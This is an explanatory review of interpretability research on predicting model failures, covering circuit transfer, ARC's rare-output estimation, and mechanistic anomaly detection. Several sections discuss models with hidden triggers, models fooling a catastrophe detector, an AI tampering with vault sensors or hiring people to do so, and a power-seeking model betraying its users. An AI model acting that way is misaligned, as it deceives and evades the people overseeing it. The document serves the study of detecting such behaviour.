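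A variable can also be accurately located and still be a poor predictor of mistakes. Directions with higher interchange accuracy generally predicted mistakes better, but this relationship disappeared as that accuracy approached 100%. Some variables in early layers strongly controlled the answer but predicted its correctness poorly, probably because the network computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

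Huang, Tao and colleagues argue that only features a model uses can reliably predict its behaviour. The bracket classifiers in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* are a counterexample. Some of their attention heads predict which rule a network follows, even though the network does not use them to apply that rule.

### The same mechanism on wrong answers

The method assumes that a model is using the known mechanism when it answers correctly, and will probably be wrong when it has stopped using it. An older experiment suggests that accuracy is only a loose guide to which mechanism the model is using. Wu, Geiger and colleagues studied the price task in Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters that was 85% accurate on it, and compared four algorithms that would each solve the task perfectly. The two based on comparisons with the ends of the range had interchange accuracies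 of 0.90 and 0.86. The other two, which used the midpoint of the range or treated the range as a single unit, had 0.70 and 0.72.

The comparison variables generalised well to new prompts. Directions found with one price range had an interchange accuracy of 0.95 on another. Accuracy was 0.83 when the researchers put irrelevant text before the question, and 0.83 when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No".

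Wu, Geiger and colleagues then repeated the test on 1,000 prompts that Alpaca had answered wrongly. Interchange accuracy was still 0.71, and its values across layers and tokens had a correlation of 0.84 with those from the original test. They conclude that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on these prompts and may only narrowly miss the right answer.

The 0.71 seems striking beside a task accuracy of zero, but it is weak evidence because a swap that does nothing can still count as a success. There are only two possible answers, so whenever the algorithm predicts that the swap will flip the answer, it predicts the wrong answer the model had already given. Chance is about 0.5 for this algorithm on ordinary prompts and may be similar here. The correlation is better evidence that the mechanism is partly the same. If so, knowing that the mechanism is present is not enough to predict a right answer,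 and a useful check has to measure how well it is working, as counterfactual simulation is meant to do.

### Right answers from other circuits

The assumption can also fail in the other direction, when a model solves a new version of a task by different means. Rai and colleagues tested this with their 136 pairs of prompt variants. To decide whether a circuit had failed to transfer, they estimated how much faithfulness scores vary by chance. They drew two random resamples of the same 200 test prompts, compared a circuit's scores on them, and repeated this 2,000 times. The noise floor is the difference that only 5% of these comparisons exceeded. They counted a transfer as a failure if one variant's circuit, tested on the other variant, scored lower than that variant's own circuit by more than the larger of the two variants' noise floors.

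The median noise floor was 5.6 percentage points, with a range of 1.3 to 21.9. The largest failures, such as the 66-point shortfall of the first-object circuit on questions about the eighth object, are far above the noise floor. Others are marginal, such as a shortfall of 5.9 points against a floor of 5.3. The floors account only for variation from the choice of test prompts. Using different prompts to search for the circuit adds more variation. When two circuits were found from separate halves of the same data, only 58% of the connections in either circuit appeared in both.

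In seven pairs, neither circuit transferred to the other variant. Three of these pairs, one for each model, come from replacing names such as Mary and John in the name task with "Person X" and "Person Y". Yet Llama-3.1-8B answered 100% of the prompts correctly in both versions. A monitor that flagged every answer the original circuit could not account for might therefore raise many false alarms.

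A single variable may survive such changes better than a whole circuit. The variable "the first name is the answer" could stay in the same place even if different connections compute it, which would fit the near-perfect result with Chinese names.

How well a circuit transfers also depends on which prompt variant researchers used to find it. In Llama, a circuit found on prompts with three names scored 0.98 on prompts with two, higher than the two-name circuit's 0.90. The two-name circuit scored 0.57 on prompts with three names. In sequence completion, by contrast, circuits transferred in both directions for all nine pairs of variants.

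### Finding text that misleads a character counter

Knowing a mechanism can sometimes suggest a harmful input before anyone has tried it. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens without direct information about their length, so it has to count characters.

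1. Attention heads in the first layers add up token lengths to estimate how many characters the current line contains. At each line break, similar heads record the length of the finished line.
2. Other heads compare the two numbers and respond when the current line is slightly shorter than the previous ones.
3. Later layers combine the remaining space with the length of the likely next word, and predict a line break if the word does not fit.

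In the main example, the lines are about 50 characters wide, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". The model gives a line break a probability of 0.79. The character count occupies a six-dimensional part of the activations, and overwriting it with a different count changes the model's prediction.

Gurnee and colleagues then examined the counting heads on a wider range of text. These heads normally attend from one line break to the previous one, but in listings of code changes they sometimes attend to the symbols `@@`, which separate parts of the listing and may be a sensible place to restart a count. The researchers then inserted `@@` into the aluminum prompt, where it has no such meaning. The heads still attended to it, and the insertion disrupted the model's prediction of a line break.

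To check whether any odd insertion would disrupt the line-break prediction, they tried 180 pairs of characters at the same places in the prompt. Most pairs moderately lowered the probability of a line break but left it as the most likely prediction. A few disrupted the prediction badly, and most of those are common in code or as separators. Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more.

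This forecast about an unusual input was successful, but it relied only partly on the description of the counting mechanism. According to that description, `@@` should just add two characters to the line. Gurnee and colleagues got the warning from running the same heads on different text, and they found the other disruptive pairs by trying many. All 180 tests used the same prompt. The researchers did not work out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, so their account can't be used to predict its behaviour on documents whose line width changes partway through.

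### Models too large for a short description

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) mainly objects that such work seeks a description both faithful to a huge model and short enough for a person to grasp. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if a paragraph could capture its behaviour, a far smaller model would probably have been enough. Any summary has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes a similar view, that faithful explanations grow more complex with the systems they explain until they are useless.

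Huang, Tao and colleagues reply that a partial description can already improve predictions. Nobody has a full account of how a model answers questions on abstract algebra or law, but the questions share a multiple-choice format, and the variable for the chosen option is enough for a check. The check only has to show that the usual mechanism is working badly on an unusual case, which is closer to anomaly detection than to explanation.

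Some descriptions are also longer than they need to be. Gurnee and colleagues first found the character count as ten separate features, each active over a range of counts, and later saw that these features trace out a single curve. They call the extra complexity of a description that misses such structure a "complexity tax". Finding the curve took considerable work, even though they already knew that the quantity was a count.

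The reply works for narrow questions about known tasks but leaves much of the objection unanswered. Checking the price variable helps only if someone has already located it and recognises that the new input is a price question. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead of tracing individual circuits. The directions that Huang, Tao and colleagues swap are such patterns, so the two sides may agree more about which measurements are useful than about whether those measurements will ever together explain a whole model.

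## Estimating rare outputs from a network's weights

Huang, Tao and colleagues' check works only on an input that someone already has. ARC, which released the AlgoZoo networks, is trying to deduce from a network's weights how often it will produce a rare and dangerous output, even if no one has found an input that causes it.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes the problem using an input distribution $D$, a network $M$ and a catastrophe detector $C$, a program that returns 1 if an output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The aim is to estimate

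$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[\,C(M(x)) = 1\,]$$

and then to train the network to make this probability smaller. (A clever network might fool the detector, which ARC hopes to prevent by a separate method, mechanistic anomaly detection.) The obvious approach is to run the network on random inputs from $D$ and count the catastrophes. But if 10,000 inputs produce none, the probability could be one in 100,000 or one in a trillion. ARC calls the task low probability estimation when the probability is too small for sampling to detect. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Samples of today's inputs would reveal nothing wrong.

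### Sampling and deduction

Suppose a network takes $n$ bits as input, and a rough argument from its structure gives an estimate of 0 for its average output. Someone then runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. An estimator based on sampling returns 1. A mechanistic estimator, which may only use what can be deduced from the network's structure, returns $100/2^n$, or about $8 \times 10^{-29}$ for $n = 100$. It includes the 100 checked outputs but still uses 0 for all the others, because nothing deduced from the structure connects them to those 100.

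If the network outputs 1 for every input, the mechanistic estimate is badly wrong. The sampling estimate is well founded if the inputs were random, since a network that output 1 on less than 97% of inputs would have less than a 5% chance of doing so 100 times in a row. ARC accepts the bad estimate until someone explains why the output is always 1, and believes that a short explanation would exist. ARC is this strict because a sample average gives no information about inputs too rare to appear in the sample.

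ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by the ARC researcher Michael Winer, gives the working rule that one should never assume unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. The rule applies to single neurons as well as the whole network. Under this rule, an estimator may examine randomly chosen inputs, as long as it does not extrapolate from them.

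Deduction is most useful when a rare event has several causes. Suppose the detector returns 1 only if three conditions all hold, each has a probability of one in a million under $D$, and the structure of the network and of $D$ implies that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}.$$

Sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs to find one case. Estimating the probabilities of the three conditions separately takes about three million runs, or fewer if we understand the structure of each condition. Multiplying these probabilities gives the right answer only if the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the catastrophe would be as likely as each condition alone, at one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate.

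### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network design has a mechanistic (deductive) estimator that is at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. The estimator must be given a suitable explanation of the particular network, which can be about as long as the list of weights and doesn't have to be understandable to people.

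In symbols, let $M_\theta(c, x)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$, where $x$ is a random input and $c$ is a context that specifies the question. Let $\pi$ be the explanation and $G$ the estimator. Averaging $1/\epsilon^2$ sampled outputs gives an expected squared error of $\epsilon^2$ times the variance of the output. The principle requires $G$ to do at least as well on average over contexts,

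$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta, \pi, c, \epsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \epsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big],$$

in the time it takes to run the network about $1/\epsilon^2$ times. The context prevents a trick. If there were only one question, the explanation could simply state the answer. Since $\pi$ cannot depend on $c$, a single explanation has to help with many questions.

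ARC defends the principle by arguing that sampling can beat a deduction only by picking up a pattern that the deduction missed, and that a better explanation could then include that pattern. For example, the formula $(x_1 \wedge x_2) \wedge (x_2 \wedge x_3)$ is true only when all three bits are 1. Each bracket is true for a quarter of random inputs, so treating the brackets as independent gives an estimate of 1/16 for the whole formula. The right answer is 1/8, because $x_2$ appears in both brackets. An explanation that includes the shared bit corrects the estimate without sampling.

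This is an intuition, not a proof. An explanation would be of little use if nobody could find it, so ARC also conjectures that a second algorithm could build the explanation while the network trains, using an amount of compute comparable to the training.

### Carrying statistics through the layers

ARC's main result so far concerns untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) take ordinary layered networks with random weights and estimate each network's average output over independent standard Gaussian inputs, without running the network on any input.

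Cumulant propagation uses cumulants to summarize how the activations in each layer are distributed. First-order cumulants are the averages, second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure departures from a Gaussian distribution. The method updates this summary one step at a time.

1. The inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlations, and all their higher cumulants are zero.
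2. Multiplying by a weight matrix changes the cumulants in a way that simple algebra gives exactly. The mean of a weighted sum, for instance, is the weighted sum of the means.
3. For the ReLU step, the method replaces ReLU and its powers with polynomials that fit them well under a Gaussian distribution, and computes the new cumulants from those.
4. After the last layer, the first-order cumulants are the estimate.

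If a tiny network outputs $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ and its inputs are standard Gaussians, each ReLU averages $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.40$, so the average output is $3 \times 0.40 - 2 \times 0.40 = 0.40$. In deeper networks, later units sum many activations that are not Gaussian and are slightly correlated. If the layers are wide and the weights random, these sums are still nearly Gaussian, and a few low-order cumulants describe most of their deviation from a Gaussian.

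For networks of width $n$ and fixed depth, keeping cumulants up to order $K$ gives a mean squared error of order $1/n^K$. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues prove that, for polynomial activation functions and sufficiently high accuracy, their best method needs about $n$ times less computation than sampling. They expect the proof to extend to ReLU, which they used in their experiments. At width 256, the best versions of the method were around 1,000 times more efficient than sampling for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times more efficient for networks with four. With eight layers, versions that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the current code often takes longer to run than sampling.

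The advantage was greater for rare events. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether a value exceeds 3, so the average output became the probability of passing the test. Their mechanistic method used about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. When the probability was about 1 in 570,000, the method's typical error was under 30% of that probability. With 5,695 samples, there is only a 1% chance of seeing such an event, and the typical error of the sampling estimate is ten times the probability, which is worse than always guessing zero. The mechanistic method was more accurate than every alternative tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,695.

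Gross and colleagues' proofs assume the worst about whatever they leave out, whereas cumulant propagation treats it as a typical random remainder. This makes the estimates much tighter, but they come with no guarantee for any particular network. The theorems bound the average error over random weights, and training changes weights in far from random ways. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that particular high-order cumulants can become important in a trained network, and the method would drop them. ARC hopes that an explanation of the network, updated slightly at every training step, could identify which ones to keep. It compares the present result to the base case of a proof by induction, where the missing inductive step is the extension to trained networks. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve the estimates for random networks, with at least $100,000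 in prizes. AIcrowd, which runs the contest, describes methods for trained networks as the ultimate goal.

### Trained language models and AlgZoo

ARC's earlier *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* did use trained networks. It tested methods for estimating how often small transformers with one, two or four layers would output a particular next token. The inputs came from eight distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters or random English words, and the target tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was limited to about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once in ordinary sampling.

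The methods that did best use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a different distribution $q$ that makes the target token much more likely, and correct for this by giving each input a weight:

$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[M(x) = t] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x) = t]\right].$$

An input that is 1,000 times more likely under $q$ than under the original distribution $p$ gets a weight of 1/1,000. The researchers constructed $q$ using gradients, which indicate the prompt tokens that would raise the target's score.

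The alternative was to fit a distribution to the model's activations and extrapolate to rare values. The better version splits the final activations into two uncorrelated parts, treats them as independent, and combines every first part with every second part, so 1,000 real runs yield a million artificial ones. This method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling. It also isn't mechanistic by Winer's rule, because it estimates the distribution of activations from samples.

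Importance sampling only works if it can find inputs that produce the output. ARC gives the counterexample of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into one of $2^{256}$ possible outputs. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the function as random immediately gives a probability of about $2^{-256}$. If a model behaved badly only when a similar function gave a particular output, no search could feasibly find an example. The tested models were not like this, so the experiments don't show whether deduction would give better estimates than importance sampling in the cases where ARC expects to need it.

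The AlgZoo networks are a cleaner test, because their inputs are standard Gaussian numbers and their tasks are simple. For ARC, explaining such a network means producing a good mechanistic estimate of its accuracy. The ten-weight network for comparing two numbers shows what success looks like. Close to the line $x_0 = x_1$, the two coefficients in its score difference, $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, agree to about one part in $2^{11}$. The network therefore changes its answer on a line that is very slightly tilted, and is wrong only in the thin wedges between the two lines. Under a standard Gaussian all directions are equally likely, so the error rate is the wedges' share of a full circle,

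$$\frac{1}{2\pi \times 2^{11}} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}.$$

This takes a handful of operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to see a few errors.

For the 32-weight network, which is 98.5% accurate, the researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. They have not managed this for the 432-weight network, which has 16 neurons. One of its neurons approximately stores the largest number before the latest one, and another stores how far the latest number exceeds that. Three more help to compute the largest number with one position left out. This is useful for finding the second-largest number, which becomes the maximum when the largest is left out. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that nobody has explained, and small errors in the description of the first five add up as the description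 gets more complex. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough if a mechanistic estimate matched sampling on this network. Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, writes in a comment on his 2026 essay *Returning to ARC* that ARC cannot yet succeed "even for the simplest networks".

### Estimates under a new distribution

If ARC's methods worked for trained networks, the general transfer bound, $w$ times the original rate, would become far more useful. Seeing no catastrophe in 10,000 samples gives 95% confidence that the original rate is below about 0.03%. If a shift makes inputs up to $w = 1{,}000$ times more likely, the new rate could be as high as 30%. If the original rate were $10^{-18}$, the new rate would be at most one in a billion even with $w = 10^9$. However, the bound requires a true upper limit on the original rate, and a mechanistic estimate is only a best guess.

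A better option is to repeat the calculation for the new distribution. Suppose the two numbers in the ten-weight network now have a correlation of $\rho = 0.98$. They are close together more often, so the density of inputs along the line $x_0 = x_1$ rises by a factor of $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)} \approx 10$, and the error rate rises to about 1 in 1,300. This calculation requires no new runs of the network, because the position of the wedges depends only on the weights.

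Other parts of an explanation depend on the input distribution. A detector requires the same three conditions on any input, but their independence depends on $D$ and has to be established again for each new distribution. So does the claim that high-order cumulants are small, which Wu, Lecomte and colleagues prove only for independent Gaussian inputs. The context $c$ in the matching sampling principle could in theory describe the input distribution, so that one explanation would work for a whole family of distributions. But the principle covers only average accuracy over contexts, not accuracy on a distribution that someone has chosen because the network fails on it.

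When nobody knows what the new inputs will be, ARC suggests using a distribution "wide enough" to give every possible input in deployment at least a small probability. But widening the distribution lowers the probability of any particular dangerous input. Matolcsi (2025), in *Low Probability Estimation*, discusses Christiano's example of a model that behaves well until it receives the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published number designed to be extremely hard to factor. Each factor has about 1,024 bits, so the probability that a random number of that length is one of them is around $10^{-308}$. Even a perfect estimate of the chance of bad behaviour would be tiny, and training the network to reduce it would probably have no effect on the hidden behaviour.

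ARC recognises the problem and wants a way to describe distributions that nobody can sample from, such as "prompts that contain the factors of RSA-2048". A mechanistic estimator could in principle handle such distributions, but a person or search algorithm would first have to suspect that factorisations matter. Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, thinks it may be very hard to describe a realistic distribution on which a model is likely to misbehave without already knowing at least one input that makes it misbehave.

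### Learning the inputs from data

For ordinary use, the relevant distribution is whatever people will send to the model, and no formula for that exists. One of ARC's suggestions is to treat a generative model and the network as a single system. The generative model turns random noise into realistic inputs, so the combined system has a simple input distribution. But an explanation then has to cover the generative model too, and that model's outputs may not resemble the inputs that arrive after the distribution shifts.

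Winer describes a more general approach of learning the input distribution from samples but analysing the network by deduction. For example, nobody can deduce how often people ask for help with homework, so that has to come from data. Winer argues that learning the inputs from samples is safe because nothing has optimised nature to look good to people, whereas training has optimised the network to do so, and possibly to deceive them.

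His simplest case is an input that follows a Gaussian distribution with a known spread and an unknown mean. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 and an analysis of the weights shows that the network does something dangerous whenever the input exceeds 4. If 100 samples average 0, the estimated probability of danger is about 1 in 32,000. An error of 0.1 in the mean, which is typical for 100 samples, would change this to 1 in 21,000 or 1 in 48,000, depending on the direction of the error. Finding even one dangerous output by running the network on samples would take tens of thousands of them.

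That accuracy comes from assuming a Gaussian shape. If one input in 1,000 came from another source and was always near 5, the true probability would be about 1 in 1,000, but 100 samples would have a 90% chance of including none of these inputs. Winer acknowledges that the method needs some prior assumption about the distribution. He also says ARC has spent "very little time" on the problem, although he now sees it as a series of well-defined technical questions.

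Matolcsi raised a similar difficulty before this approach was developed. Suppose an analysis shows that a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties were independent, the probability of all three would be $(2/10{,}000)^3 = 8 \times 10^{-12}$. But people who write unkind prompts may also tend to write untrue ones, so the real probability could be millions of times higher. Studying the weights may not reveal this correlation, because it comes from how people write prompts.

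According to Matolcsi, ARC answers that an estimate only has to reflect what the model has learned. If the weights encode a link between unkindness and untruth, the explanation should include it. Such an estimate may be enough to catch a model that is waiting for an opportunity to misbehave, since the model needs some idea of when the opportunity will come. Matolcsi finds the position reasonable but points out that it means giving up on predicting accidental misbehaviour, because a model has no reason to have learned how often people will accidentally provoke it. He also says he still could not explain what "knowing as much as the model" meant after a year at ARC.

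Winer's distinction between the network and nature is also becoming harder to maintain. Users paste in text that other models wrote, and AI agents read web pages and messages that may come from other agents. Training has shaped those inputs too, and an attacker may have written some of them to cause a failure. Samples still represent the current mixture of inputs fairly, but that mixture can change quickly and in directions someone has chosen. In the discussion of his essay, Christiano accepts that the learned account of the data has to generalise well, and wants to keep it separate from the analysis of the network. Even a perfect analysis of the weights would therefore leave the forecast dependent on a model of the inputs, which could fail when the inputs shift.

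Games avoid this difficulty because their rules define every possible position. Christiano expects a successful method could estimate how often one chess program beats another from a given position, using less computation than playing the games would take. If a program would play badly in certain positions, its estimated win rate should be lower there, even if nobody had ever seen it do so.

Matolcsi doubts that anything similar is possible for language models. He asks how one could estimate the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random words, writes at least 100 words and ends with a death threat. The model could reach such an ending by a great many unlikely routes, and if it can search the web, the probability also depends on what it finds there. When he wrote, ARC's evidence consisted mainly of the language-model experiments, where its preferred method did worse than importance sampling,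 and a theorem about a toy problem. The later results on random networks are a substantial advance, but they do not answer his question about trained networks.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives the programme about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete. He is confident that explanations of trained networks exist, but thinks that finding them is more likely than not to be much harder than training the networks. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

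## Detecting when a familiar output has an unfamiliar cause

ARC's plan for estimating rare failures needs a program that can recognise a catastrophic output. No such program can help if the bad output looks exactly like a good one. Paul Christiano proposed a remedy in 2022, in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Researchers would first explain why a network produces a certain output on inputs they trust. They would then flag any new input on which the output is the same but the explanation no longer accounts for it. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.)

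### A diamond in a vault

Suppose cameras film a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what they will show over the next hour under various plans for guarding it. The owner wants the diamond to stay where it is, so they look for a plan under which the model predicts that the cameras will still show it. But the footage would look the same if a robber replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered with the cameras.

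In a very simplified model, part A is active when the diamond will be in place, and part B is active when someone will put a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera. The model predicts a picture of the diamond if either part is active. Nobody tampers with the cameras in the trusted examples, so B is never active there, and "A causes the prediction" explains the predictions in all of them. When a new plan involves a photograph, the prediction is the same as usual but A is inactive, so the explanation fails. The owner then gets a warning without having to know what A or B stands for.

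A description can leave out B, just as it can leave out the ReLU unit that switches on only at 10, and still match the network on every familiar input. The omission would mislead anyone who used the description to predict the network's behaviour, but in detection it triggers the alarm.

Christiano's method looks for unusual processing, rather than unusual inputs as ordinary anomaly detection does. It should not flag an odd input that the network handles in the usual way. Counterfactual simulation has a similar aim, but a researcher has to supply the algorithm first. Christiano's method has four steps, each of which relies on an assumption.

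1. Collect trusted inputs on which the diamond appears on camera because it is really there. This assumes that people can rule out tampering, or at least keep it below some small rate $\epsilon$.
2. Explain why the model predicts this picture, using only its weights and the distribution of inputs. Christiano does not expect a proof, so this step assumes a weaker notion of explanation, which ARC was still trying to define, and a way to find explanations in large networks.
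3. For each new input with the same prediction, measure how much of the prediction the explanation accounts for. This assumes that an explanation of average behaviour can be applied to a single case.
4. If it accounts for too little, reject the plan or ask a person to investigate. This assumes that false alarms are rare and that stopping is safe.

A real explanation would combine many reasons, and tampering might be among them because it has some small probability even in training. Christiano's test therefore considers parts of the explanation. In the simplest case, the diamond can appear safe for $N$ separate reasons with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$. A set $S$ of reasons is plausibly good if it accounts for nearly all the trusted cases,

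$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \;\ge\; (1-\epsilon)\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k,$$

and the system raises an alarm if any plausibly good set fails to account for the new case.

Suppose that $\epsilon$ is 0.1%, and that nobody tries to steal the diamond in 90% of the trusted cases, a lock stops the robber in 9.99%, and tampering explains the remaining 0.01%. A set that omits tampering still accounts for 99.99% of the cases, so it is plausibly good, and new tampering triggers an alarm. A set that omits the lock accounts for only 90.01%, so it is not plausibly good, and a robber stopped by the lock does not trigger an alarm. But if there were 200 kinds of lock, each responsible for about 0.05% of the cases, a plausibly good set could omit any one of them, and every lock would cause false alarms. Christiano thinks this problem is manageable, for example by making $\epsilon$ smaller. It is more important to restrict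 how an explanation can be divided. If a set could omit any individual case, some plausibly good set would always omit the case being checked, and every input would trigger an alarm.

### An explanation that still holds after a theft

A reader of Christiano's post objected that the explanation would refer to circuits inside the model, not to diamonds. Some of those circuits might track a property that coincides with the presence of a stable object on every trusted input but isn't identical to it. After a theft, they might produce the usual picture in the usual way. The explanation would still account for the prediction, so the method would raise no alarm.

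Christiano replied that the alarm goes off if even one plausibly good part of the explanation fails, even if other parts also cover the new case. He also asked what would have happened to the diamond in such a case. If the model is wrong about what the cameras will show, more training can correct it. If it correctly predicts that they will show the diamond undisturbed after a theft, he could not see how the same mechanism would produce both that prediction and the normal ones. He tentatively thought this cannot happen, but accepted that settling the question would require a precise notion of explanation.

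Another reader suggested a model that computes, on every input, whether to tell the truth or betray its users. This computation helps produce the good outputs in training, so it belongs in the explanation. Christiano answered that in training the result is always "tell the truth". A part of the explanation that replaces the computation with this constant result therefore accounts for all the trusted cases, but it fails on the first input where the result changes.

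Matolcsi is less confident. In a series of critical posts that ARC announced on its site, he argues that a model which always seeks power would betray its users for the same reason it used to behave well. Such a model might also have taken small, unnoticed subversive actions in training. In that case the outcome was not constant, and Christiano's argument works only if those actions were rarer than $\epsilon$.

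### False alarms from harmless surprises

Christiano pointed out that harmless events can also break an explanation. If nobody tries to rob the vault in the trusted examples, a clever defence against a robber is as unfamiliar as tampering, and the method may flag both. In Matolcsi's example, a robber sends in a swarm of nanobots, and the AI system shoots them down with a swarm of its own. The diamond never leaves the vault, but it is hard to say that the usual reason kept it there. Matolcsi expects false alarms whenever a robber brings a slightly different drill, while others at ARC expected them only in more outlandish situations. He admits that the disagreement is hard to pin down without an algorithm whose alarms can be counted.

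Such alarms are acceptable for some uses. If the aim is to catch a model that turns against its users, people could examine every flagged case. For the vault, Christiano suggested adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, and asking why the two readings agree. When a clever defence works, both readings look right because the diamond is there, as in every trusted example. When someone tampers with both sensors, the diamond's presence no longer explains why the readings agree. ARC set this idea aside until it had a better account of explanations.

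A later version relies on half-finished tampering making the sensors disagree. If someone deletes half the steps of an honest plan, a robber may get the diamond, but the sensors will still agree, whereas deleting half the steps of a tampering plan may leave only one sensor showing the diamond. Matolcsi thinks this is clever but finds cases where it fails. If a robber tries to tamper with the sensors and the AI system protects both, deleting half of the system's plan leaves one sensor unprotected, so the honest plan looks like tampering. ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution. An AI system that hired people to tamper might also escape detection, because half of a hiring plan may not produce half of the tampering.

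ARC hopes to avoid the hiring problem by deleting parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan. Matolcsi says he never understood how that would work. For example, an honest plan succeeds partly because gravity is constant, and he has no idea whether deleting that fact from the explanation would make the predicted picture incoherent.

### Regularities that nobody can derive

ARC often considers an easier problem, in which a slow, trusted model defines the right answers and a fast, untrusted model has learned to give the same ones. An anomaly is an input on which the two disagree, and the detector has to find it without running the slow model. In Matolcsi's chess example, the slow model is an exhaustive search and the fast one is a strong neural network. They often choose the same move, but he can't imagine finding counterparts of the search's steps in the network's activations. An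 explanation of their agreement might have to include, as an unexplained observation, that the network tends to find good moves. If the models could search the web, the explanation would also have to include facts about what they find there.

A bare observation, such as "the network usually finds good moves", does not help the detector recognise from the activations a position where the network will deliberately play a bad one. Christiano would not count it as an explanation, because he thinks an argument has to go through which activations are correlated and why that leads to the output, not simply assert that the model works. This standard keeps explanations informative but makes them harder to find, and Christiano thought in 2022 that finding them might be impossible. He was still optimistic, partly because in the hard cases he knew of, training could not produce an honest reporter even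 with correct labels, so every other approach would probably fail there too.

There has been little progress on these questions since. In June 2026, Michael Winer of ARC wrote that nobody had turned the idea into "a mathematically well-defined conjecture", let alone provided serious evidence for it. Winer could not say how the method would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but the method is mostly on hold while they study why models perform well.

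### Language models with two ways of answering

Researchers can run experiments before they have a definition, by building models that produce similar outputs by two different methods. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 models, one for each combination of eight language models and twelve sets of yes-or-no questions. Each model was trained to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contains the name Bob. For example, Bob's rule for addition adds one to the first digit of every sum, so a model following it should accept 25 + 14 = 49 and reject 25 + 14 = 39. Another of Bob's rules places a city in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich.

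The detector learned only from Alice's easy questions, meaning the easiest quarter. At each layer, a linear probe estimated whether the right answer was yes. Mallen and colleagues collected the probes' outputs for each question into a list $x$ and computed the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of these lists. The anomaly score of a new question is its Mahalanobis distance,

$$\sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)},$$

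which is large when the probes' outputs are unusual in size or in combination. The test was to tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. With the best probes, the average AUROC (another name for the ranking score AUC-ROC) was 0.95. Scores were close to 1 on most arithmetic tasks and lower on tasks where the models had hardly learned Bob's rule.

The activations also contained information about the right answer when the output was wrong. On Bob's hard questions, the best probe trained on Alice's easy ones had an AUROC of 0.79 for the true answer. Probes that had learned Bob's answers scored 0.53, and probes on Alice's own hard questions could reach 0.87. Probing worked best in the middle layers, since probes on later layers sometimes predicted the model's output instead of the true answer.

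The 0.95 was too optimistic. Every trusted prompt contained the name Alice and no anomalous prompt did, so a detector could succeed just by detecting the name. In a follow-up, the research group EleutherAI used 16 names for Alice's role and 16 for Bob's. The trusted prompts used four of the Alice names, and the test prompts used the other twelve and twelve of the Bob names. The best average for the model Mistral 7B was 0.87. It rose to 0.94 when the detector also had access to the whole batch of test prompts, without labels showing which were anomalous, but that cannot help catch the first anomaly as it happens.

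*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tests a wider range of detectors and adds a second model, Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows AUROC for some of the tasks.

| Questions | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
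| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Population of a city | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of a review | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
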